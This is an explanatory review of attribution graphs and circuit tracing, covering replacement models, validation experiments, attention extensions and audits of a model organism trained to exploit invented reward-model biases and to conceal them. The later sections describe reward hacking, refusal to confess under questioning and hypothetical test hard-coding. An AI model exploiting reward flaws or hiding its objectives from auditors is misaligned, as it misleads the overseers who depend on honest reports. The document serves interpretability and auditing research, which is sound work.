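Sparse feature circuits rely on gradient estimates, which are inaccurate when a feature's effect is nonlinear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) avoid this problem by building a replacement model, a second network in which the direct effect of one feature on another is linear for a given prompt. They call the resulting feature graphs attribution graphs. The edges are exact only for the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model through different computations.

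### Training a stand-in for the MLP layers

The curved effects come largely from the MLP layers, so Ameisen and colleagues replace these with a cross-layer transcoder. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations at that layer are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

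$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $y^\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature becomes more active, so it does little to reduce activations that are already large.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the figures were 10 million features, 88 active at a time and an error of about 11.5%.

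A cross-layer transcoder keeps the graphs short because each of its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information layer after layer, and transcoders trained separately for each layer need a new feature every time. One prompt asked for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. The graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of seven Copenhagen features. In the graph from the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replaced all seven.

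### Fixing the computation for one prompt

When run on its own, the replacement model is too inaccurate to explain the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. Errors in early layers also feed into later ones and can grow.

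They therefore build a *local* replacement model, which applies to only one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record its activations. Then, at every layer and token, they add the reconstruction error $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ to the transcoder's output as a constant. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph, with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones.

They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current token, with a key vector computed at each earlier token. The resulting weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much information the head takes from each earlier token. Given those weights, whatever the head carries across is a linear function of the activations at the earlier tokens. Normalisation, which the model applies before each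 attention and MLP layer, divides an activation by a measure of its size. With the patterns and denominators frozen, both steps only multiply by fixed numbers and add.

The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement is no evidence that the features are right, since the error constants would make up for whatever a badly trained transcoder missed. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Testing whether the two networks work in the same way requires making the same change to both and comparing their responses.

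### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the scores of the most likely next tokens. A feature counts as a separate node at each token where it is active. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell\to t}\, e_t$$

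Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the direction it writes to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ maps a vector written at layer $\ell$ to its effect where the target reads. It sums every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but leaves out routes through other MLP layers. An influence that passes through a third feature therefore appears as two edges rather than being added to the direct one. A single backward pass from a target gives every edge into it.

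A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edges plus any constant term. In the invented example of test-cheating, feature $c$ has input $1.5a-0.5b-1$. When $a$ (tests are visible) has activation 2 and $b$ (the task is understood) has activation 1, the edge from $a$ to $c$ is 3.0 and the edge from $b$ is −0.5. With the constant −1, they give $c$ an activation of 1.5. Removing $a$ would lower the input of $c$ by 3.0, but the activation of $c$ would fall by only 1.5, because it cannot go below zero. The edge gives the exact contribution of $a$ to the input of $c$, but it can overstate how much ablating $a$ would change $c$ and everything after it.

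In a sparse feature circuit, a path from one SAE feature to another runs through the model's own MLP layers, whose gradients change with the activation. The local replacement model avoids this problem because its only remaining nonlinearities are the thresholds of the features themselves.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, then

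$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other through paths of any length. They rank the nodes by influence on the output, keep those that together account for about 80% of it, and then keep the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

The pruning threshold affects how much the graph explains. For one prompt about an acronym, the standard threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This means about 70% of the input to the important nodes came from features and input tokens, and the rest came from error nodes or pruned nodes. A looser threshold kept 236 nodes and raised the score to 0.87. The ranking uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish features that promote the output from features that suppress it.

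A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers make it readable by grouping features with similar roles into "supernodes". In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features were active on the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three fed the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed.

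The simplified diagrams by Ameisen and colleagues depend on a person's judgement as well as the calculated edges. They also leave out necessary but dull features, such as one that activates when the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

### Reading and testing the Dallas graph

The best-known attribution graph comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a model trained to exploit known reward-model biases. The graph is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly continued with "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have associated Dallas with Austin directly.

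One path in the graph goes from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which promote a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say Austin". Another goes from features for the word "capital" to a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. On this reading, the model uses both the intermediate step through Texas and a direct association.

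That reading describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

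In a second test, Lindsey and colleagues predicted a specific new answer. They identified features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than inhibition alone, because damaging a network can easily make it lose a correct answer but is unlikely to make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had activated. Similar swaps with places that were not US states sometimes needed much stronger activations, perhaps because those features fit less well into the rest of the circuit.

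A comparable experiment on reward hacking would need two prompts that lead to different cheats. If a graph attributed a hard-coded answer to features for a particular test, swapping in features for another test should make the model hard-code that test's answer instead.

### Constrained patching and trivial confirmations

Changing a cross-layer feature in the original model is awkward because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output depends partly on layer 2's. If an experimenter adds the feature's direction at both layers, layer 3 receives the effect twice, once directly and once through layer 2.

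Constrained patching prevents this double counting. The experimenter picks a last layer for the intervention, say layer 10, and takes the MLP outputs from an ordinary run. They change the feature's contribution to each output up to layer 10, then hold those outputs fixed so that the intervention causes no further changes to them. Later layers are recomputed from the changed outputs. In these experiments, attention patterns also keep their original values.

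As a result, some confirmations of the graph are trivial. Suppose the graph predicts that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises a token's score. If B reads from a layer inside the fixed range, nothing between A and B can change in response to an intervention on A, and the change in B's input follows from the same weights that produced the edge. Inhibiting A must therefore weaken B as predicted, even if the graph describes the model poorly. Ameisen and colleagues write that this first effect comes "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the output also change.

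In the Dallas experiment, the weakening of the Texas features may have been partly guaranteed in this way, depending on the layers involved. The changes in the model's answers were not guaranteed, because the final layers were not constrained. This is why Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important validation.

The experiments are also coarse. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers used negative multiples. They usually tried several end layers and chose the one with the largest effect. Such a test can show that a group of features pushes the output in the predicted direction, but not that the edge has the right size.

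### Mechanistic unfaithfulness

A replacement model is mechanistically unfaithful if it reproduces the original model's activations but computes them in a different way. The Copenhagen prompt may be an example. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read because it omits part of the model's computation.

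Paths with several steps are the riskiest to rely on, because each edge can be exact in the replacement model while the path as a whole has no counterpart in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so graph influence is a fairly good guide to which features will respond. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer after the intervention, the resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement worsened over later layers, especially in the size of the changes.

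The accuracy of short paths therefore doesn't carry over to long ones. Explaining reward hacking might well require a long path, from a feature that detects a visible test, through several intermediate features, to the output of a hard-coded constant.

Later work shows that paths with several steps can matter in real models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied how the Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have not yet written. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant" and wrote "an". Ablating such features made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, while multiplying them by five helped the models that had failed. Hanna and Ameisen then changed the same features but froze all others, so that only direct effects could reach the output. These effects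 were much weaker, and multiplying the features now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, which is consistent with the graphs. The experiment does not confirm which intermediate features carry it, because all of them were frozen together.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, traces circuits without a trained replacement model. It uses the model's own MLP neurons and finds that they are as sparse a basis as SAE features. On the subject–verb agreement tests of Marks and colleagues, about 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. Using neurons removes the risk that a transcoder computes something different from the model. But the edges again rely on gradients, and polysemantic neurons remain hard to label.

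### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes can block an explanation completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, probably because the transcoder had been trained on little text like it, so the graph could not show what in the request had activated the refusal features. Even for an ordinary test sentence ending in "telephone", only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to tokens in the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. Long transcripts of an agent editing files and running tests may also differ from the transcoder's training text, in which case their graphs would contain more error nodes.

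Attribution graphs also don't explain how the model chooses where to attend, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on the correct answer, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the choice of where to attend. Hard-coding a test would probably raise the same problem. If a model copies the expected value 9 from a visible test into its function, the graph could trace the 9 to the test, but not show why the model attended to the test instead of working out how to square a number.

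The graphs also include only active features by default. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for declining to answer, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer about an unfamiliar person therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them. A model might likewise cheat because something has suppressed a feature that normally prevents cheating. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of the millions matter. Comparing prompts where the model cheats with similar prompts where it doesn't would be a sensible way to find candidates.

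Each graph explains one token of one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, calls the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. The review cites evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show a collection of lookup tables instead, because transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometric structure. If the model does use the helix, a reader who relied on the graph would misunderstand the algorithm.

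A graph for one token can still reach far back in the text. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for that word at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing those features at the line break and activating features for "green" changed the last word, but doing the same at other tokens did not. Lindsey and colleagues found planning features like these in about half of the poems they tried. A graph for a rigged program would naturally start at the token where the cheat first becomes visible, but the decision might lie much earlier.

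"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, though it calls this difficult to quantify. The published cases are the successes, and each covers only a small part of what the model does. A clear graph of one cheating episode would therefore be useful evidence about that episode, but we would learn very little about the model from failing to find one.

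### Open tools and a replication

Anthropic released an open-source implementation in May 2025. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which builds and displays the graphs and carries out interventions. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with two billion for earlier open tools. The larger models have only per-layer transcoders, since cross-layer ones take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for a nine-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end GPU.

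The library can explain the difference between two tokens' scores instead of a single token's score. For a coding model, a researcher could ask what favoured the first token of a hard-coded answer over the first token of an honest one. Features that support both tokens would then largely cancel out.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Its graph also contained Texas features between Dallas and Austin. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, using constrained patching in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. The second most likely token, at 11.2%, was "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities other than the capital. The California features may therefore also have promoted Californian places in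 general.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. The behaviour is how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that together suppress earlier years and promote later ones, whatever the starting year.

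Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which reproduced GPT-2's next token 59% of the time. The graph for the 1711 sentence contained features that promoted larger numbers, but many behaved differently from the neurons. One of the most influential features mostly promoted years above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 after 1790. Another contributed to the output only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

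The replication is encouraging about finding relevant features but less so about describing the mechanism. A general comparison appeared partly as a set of special cases, which may reflect how sparse transcoders divide up a computation. Goodfire selected its features using a single sentence and suggests that combining many sentences might give a cleaner circuit. It also compared only the direct contributions of last-token features to the output, so it did not test the edges between features.

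The same distortion would be a serious problem in a study of hard-coding. A model that had learned to square numbers might produce a graph full of features for particular inputs, which would look like a lookup table. Researchers would need graphs for many inputs, including some that are not in the visible tests, to tell whether a model had learned to square numbers or had memorized the answers.

### Explaining attention

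To explain an attention pattern, one has to find which features shaped the key and the query. This is difficult partly because dozens of attention heads can contribute to a single edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduce that number by training the model further. They give each pair of tokens in each head a gate that is either open or closed, and the model's own keys and queries set the probability that it opens. Training then solves

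$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|G_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad CE \le \tau$$

where $|G_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $CE$ is the error in predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is a limit slightly above the original model's error. The model has to close as many gates as it can without getting noticeably worse at predicting text.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, used 0.44%. Both models' prediction error stayed close to the original, and OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge. Calculating attention's contribution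 to one graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

In one example from Draye and colleagues, the prompt asks for the opposite of "large". In both the original GPT-2 and the sparse version, features for "large" had edges leading straight to the answer "small", which leaves out the role of the word "opposite". Five heads carried 80% of this connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. The researchers could then examine what had set the keys and queries of those five heads. Features for both "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys, so the word "opposite" affected the answer by changing where the model attended, an influence that an ordinary attribution graph cannot show.

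The drawback is that the graph explains a model whose weights have changed. Draye and colleagues trained on general text, and an uncommon behaviour could change even if the sparse model's average error on such text is similar to the original's. Anyone using the method on a reward-hacking model would have to check that the sparse version still cheats on the same tasks, and even then it might cheat in a different way. The tests with transcoders covered only GPT-2, because training transcoders for OLMo was too expensive.

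OpenMOSS, another research group, keeps the original weights and extends the replacement model to cover attention. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* (2026), from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, describes these Complete Replacement Models, which add sparse attention features to the graph alongside the transcoder features. For each attention feature, the graph lists what contributed to its keys and queries. Neuronpedia offers the method for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and has redrawn the Dallas graph with attention nodes.

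## A language model trained to exploit known reward-model biases

Attribution graphs have come closest to explaining reward hacking in a language model that researchers trained to exploit a reward model's biases. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges, and its biases are systematic preferences that people don't share. Lindsey and colleagues used the graphs to trace three of the trained model's odd answers to features representing such biases, and tested the graphs by suppressing the features involved.

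### How the researchers planted the goal

Researchers at Anthropic made the model, a version of Claude Haiku, for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted to test whether other people would discover a hidden objective that the researchers already knew. Samuel Marks was first author of both this paper and *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

The researchers invented 52 reward-model biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, these included preferences for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish, and for camelCase variable names in Python, where programmers normally use snake_case.

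The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that presented the biases as the findings of a fictional study at Oxford. They then fine-tuned it on answers that exploited the biases, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour. They left five of the biases out of this later training, so the model encountered those five only in the documents. They also penalised the model for referring to the biases, and it stopped revealing them when users asked about its behaviour.

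Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used the same documents but replaced the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. An answer's reward was the number of prompt-relevant biases it exploited, as judged by another language model. A further round of DPO taught the model not to confess. Before that round, the model could explain that its film recommendations and habit of giving odds next to percentages came from biases in reward models. Afterwards, it almost never mentioned these biases under automated questioning.

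### Why the held-out biases matter

One of the held-out biases was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model wrote such verses more often as it was trained on the other biases. This increase would be expected if training had strengthened a general tendency to do what reward models supposedly rate highly, since the model should then exploit every bias in the documents more often, including those it had never practised. Learning only separate habits, such as one for chocolate and another for camelCase, would not explain the increase.

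All the biases came from the same documents, so the model might instead have learned to do whatever those documents describe, with no special role for reward models. One experiment helps to separate these explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like some new thing, such as bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. In control versions, the preference belonged to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. In the original Haiku model, the gap between satisfying reward models' preferences and satisfying other people's grew by 11 percentage points over training. The new preferences weren't in the documents, so this favours a strategy directed at reward models. But the effect is modest, and in the Llama replication the increase was within the uncertainty.

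The replication also found that generalisation depends on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate high-reward answers, it exploited the trained biases more often but the held-out ones less often than before. DPO increased both, so the difference in generalisation appeared only on the held-out biases. They suspect that their filter let through some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but the answer ignored it, and that imitating these answers taught the model to ignore the bias. In DPO, both answers in a pair would usually ignore it, so the comparison would still favour exploiting biases in general.

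### A feature that is active in every conversation

Lindsey and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart of the general strategy by training a cross-layer transcoder with ten million features on the Haiku model. They used only pretraining text, which included the documents about the biases but no assistant conversations or demonstrations of biased answers. One feature was active on this text almost only where a document mentioned the Oxford study or the biases it described.

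They then formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100, whatever the topic. When they gave the model the same questions and statements as plain text, the feature was active for only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases.

Since the words stayed the same and only the layout changed, the layout must have activated the feature. The transcoder was not trained on any conversations, so it could not have learned the association from examples of biased answers. For the same reason, it may be unreliable on conversations, so it is important to check that the feature affects what the model writes in them.

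Five other features seemed related to the biases, although the texts that activated them most were harder to interpret. Four were active in at least 68% of the conversations and the fifth in 19%. None was active on more than 3% of the plain prompts. The graphs and experiments treat these bias features as a group.

Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning most likely linked the biases to the assistant, because that was the simplest way to make the model exploit them in conversations. Comparing the same features before and after fine-tuning would test this.

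### Extra verses and emergency calls

In the graphs, the bias features work together with topic features. A feature that is active in every conversation can't determine on its own when the model adds a verse to a poem or recommends chocolate.

In the first example, a user asked for a one-line poem. The model wrote one about roses and violets, then left a gap and added four more lines, beginning with "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". It added lines like these in about 85% of samples. Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph for "And", the first word of the extra verse. The bias features received most of their input from features for AI and for the layout of a conversation. The bias features and features for poetry together activated several groups of features for adding something to a text that seems finished. Two of these groups promoted the words "And now".

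Inhibiting the bias features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. The 48% figure is lower than 85%, presumably because it was measured at one point in one transcript rather than over whole answers.

Another user asked for some top law schools. The model listed and praised five, then started a new paragraph reminding the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. According to the documents, reward models score this advice highly in answers about law, which was one of the held-out biases. When the researchers sampled 50 continuations from the start of that paragraph, 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote instead. Encouraging people to vote was a trained bias, supposedly rewarded in discussions of politics, so the trained behaviour had spread to a question that was hardly political.

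The graph for the first word of the paragraph shows how both the 9-1-1 and voting endings could arise. The bias features and features for law jointly activated features for openings such as "remember" and "by the way", for reporting emergencies or suspicious activity, and for voting and civic engagement. Of the 50 original continuations, 49 contained one of the two pieces of advice. After inhibition of the bias features, 3 of 50 (6%) mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting.

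The study's best evidence for a shared mechanism is that suppressing a single group of features nearly eliminated both a behaviour that training had rewarded and one that it had not. If the model had learned the emergency advice separately, with its own pathway to the output, the advice should have remained.

The two experiments provide less evidence about the middle of the paths, where the influence of the bias features might bypass the features for adding to a finished text. Inhibiting the bias features while holding those intermediate features at their usual values could test this. If the verse returned, the intermediate features would be enough to carry the influence.

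As in the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used negative multiples, which put the model in a state it would not reach by itself. Making equally large changes to randomly chosen features would show how much of the drop comes from the disturbance alone.

### Chocolate in soup

The third graph looks quite different. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had trained this bias into the model by directly encouraging it to mention chocolate in recipes.

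The bias features also promoted "chocolate" in this graph, both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but only weakly. Most of the support came from features that are active in recipes without any chocolate, such as those for herbs and aromatics. These features had direct positive edges to the word "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had strengthened the general strategy and had also given the model a "hardwired" tendency to mention chocolate in any recipe-related context.

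Inhibiting the bias features nevertheless changed the answer to "vegetables". An invented example shows how a weak influence can do this. Suppose the score of "chocolate" is 6.0, of which 4.5 comes from cooking features, 0.5 from the bias features and 1.0 from elsewhere, while "vegetables" has a score of 5.0 throughout:

| Intervention | Score of "chocolate" | Answer |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 6.0 | chocolate |
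| Bias features set to zero | 5.5 | chocolate |
| Bias features set to −2 times their value | 4.5 | vegetables |
| Cooking features set to zero | 1.5 | vegetables |

Setting the bias features to −2 times their value changes their contribution from 0.5 to −1.0, which is just enough for "vegetables" to win. The answer changes even though these features account for a small part of the score, because the original lead was only 1.0 and the intervention made their contribution negative instead of just removing it.

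If an experimenter only ablated or steered the bias features, the chocolate answer would look like the other two cases. Suppressing these features would stop the biased behaviour, so the experimenter might conclude that the model recommends chocolate because of its general strategy. The graph also shows the relative size of the other routes. It identifies features that the experimenter would have had little reason to test, such as one for herbs, which seems harmless in an answer about soup.

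A person using SHIFT would probably keep the herb feature, since herbs are relevant to soup. The problem is the feature's edge to "chocolate". Removing only the bias features would leave this edge in place, and the model could still recommend chocolate in recipes where chocolate had a larger lead over the alternatives.

However, the evidence for the hardwired route comes from the graph itself. For this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues describe intervening on the bias features, but suppressing the herb features would test the route more directly. The edges in this route lead straight to the output, so they at least avoid the errors that can build up over many steps.

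Trained biases may not always become habits. Encouraging people to vote was a trained bias, but it disappeared entirely when the researchers inhibited the bias features, as expected of a held-out bias that depends on the general strategy. Training may still have created a hardwired route for voting that depends on politics features, which a question about law schools would not activate. A graph for a political question could settle this. Three prompts are too few to tell how often a trained bias becomes a habit.

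### Does the model pursue approval?

Lindsey and colleagues describe a model trained to pursue or appease reward-model biases, and write that it is "thinking" about these biases whenever it acts as the assistant. Their interventions establish that the bias features help produce the biased answers on these three prompts. The held-out behaviours and the law-school experiment make it likely that one mechanism underlies several biases.

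Calling this mechanism a goal is a stronger claim. If the model aims at approval, its behaviour should depend on what it has learned about how to get approval. For example, if it were told that reward models had been corrected and now penalised chocolate, it should stop recommending chocolate. A model that had only learned to act out a list of preferences during conversations would keep recommending it. The experiment with the news articles comes closest to testing this, because it introduces preferences that were not on the list. Its result was positive but small.

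The graphs fit either description. As Lindsey and colleagues describe them, the paths run from a conversation's layout and topic to a behaviour. They don't include features for the score an answer will receive or for a comparison between possible answers. The transcoder may have failed to capture such features, especially as it was not trained on conversations. But a rule such as "in a conversation about law, add the advice that reward models are said to like" would account for the graphs without them.

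There is stronger evidence that the model has learned about the biases and can connect them with its own answers. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) added a small set of extra weights to the Llama replication and trained them to review the model's answers honestly. These weights are switched on only for the review, after the model has answered. None of the examples used to train them contained the invented biases. The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. Without the extra weights, the model never reported exploiting a bias. An ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the biased answers, so nearly half looked suspicious even to a model that had not learned about the biases.

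The written reviews often named the relevant bias. In one, the stated reason for giving a country's population was that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". Since the bias is fictional, the model must have learned about it from the training that planted it. But the model could have inferred the reason afterward by rereading the answer, noticing the population figure and matching it to the list of biases it knew. In the best version, the extra weights were also active while the model reread its answer, so the review was not based on exactly the activations that had produced the answer. Versions that did use the original activations were 85% to 87% accurate overall, compared with 96% for the best version. To separate knowledge of the biases from the motive to exploit them, one could train the same reviewer on a model that had read the documents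 but never learned to act on them.

If the graph is right, the answer that puts chocolate in soup depends mainly on a learned association between cooking and chocolate, so "pursues reward-model approval" is mostly the wrong explanation for it. Someone who saw only the model's behaviour could still reasonably describe all three answers as attempts to please a reward model.

The example also may not closely resemble reward hacking as it usually arises. In the replication, the researchers described the supposed flaws in advance and deliberately rewarded the model according to how many of these biases it exploited, so the model did not discover an accidental flaw by trial and error.

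### What the blind auditors found

Lindsey and colleagues knew about the planted goal when they looked for it. They could recognise a feature for the Oxford study because they knew the study was fictional and knew what the documents contained, and their transcoder had learned the feature from those same documents. The graphs therefore show that the method can trace a known goal to particular answers, but not whether an investigator would find an unknown goal.

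The original Anthropic team had tried to answer the question with a blind audit. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it, according to the United Nations University. SAEs helped link the model's odd behaviour to the training data about reward-model biases. The SAE work focused on features active at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. A feature active there across many conversations is likely to concern the assistant in general rather than the user's question. The researchers had trained their SAE on data that included the synthetic documents, so an auditor could start from such a feature, read the texts that activated it most, and find the descriptions of the biases.

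This use of SAEs requires only the nodes of a causal graph, because the auditors did not need to know how one feature influenced another. The features gave them an idea of what to look for, which they could then check by talking to the model or searching its training data. The audit is good evidence that features can help uncover a planted objective, but it did not test attribution graphs.

The biases could also be found without SAEs. When researchers had the original model continue a text about why "the assistant" behaved strangely, 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about the biases. The same method failed on the Llama replication after it was trained not to confess.

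Sheshadri and colleagues then applied an SAE to the replication. Other researchers had trained this SAE on the ordinary Llama model, without the synthetic documents. Sheshadri and colleagues added up each feature's activity at the assistant token over many prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as a country's population in brackets, an unnecessary decimal place or a film recommendation, and also on the documents about the biases. In the ordinary model, however, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and sometimes to text about machine learning. An auditor who saw only its label could easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues take the feature as a sign that the biases share a mechanism. They could test this by suppressing the feature and measuring whether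 biased answers become less frequent.

People can play a game like this only once because they then know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that investigated the original Haiku model with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search were key to success. The developers had also used this model while improving the agent, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

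A broader test was less favourable to SAEs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models and gave an investigating agent one extra tool at a time. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another language model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The agent received lists of features active on 50 generic prompts, and its SAEs were off-the-shelf rather than trained on the documents that described the behaviours. The human auditors had a more suitable SAE and could choose where to look.

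*AuditBench* also found that models trained on documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. The Haiku model was trained on both. Its documents described the biases, and the transcoder could turn that description into a readable feature.

Planted goals may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with their originals on web text unrelated to the finetuning. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens often revealed the subject of the training. Adding that difference to the activations made a model write text resembling its training data. This is probably because the training examples all shared some concept, so the model learned to keep that concept active all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data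 mostly removed the effect.

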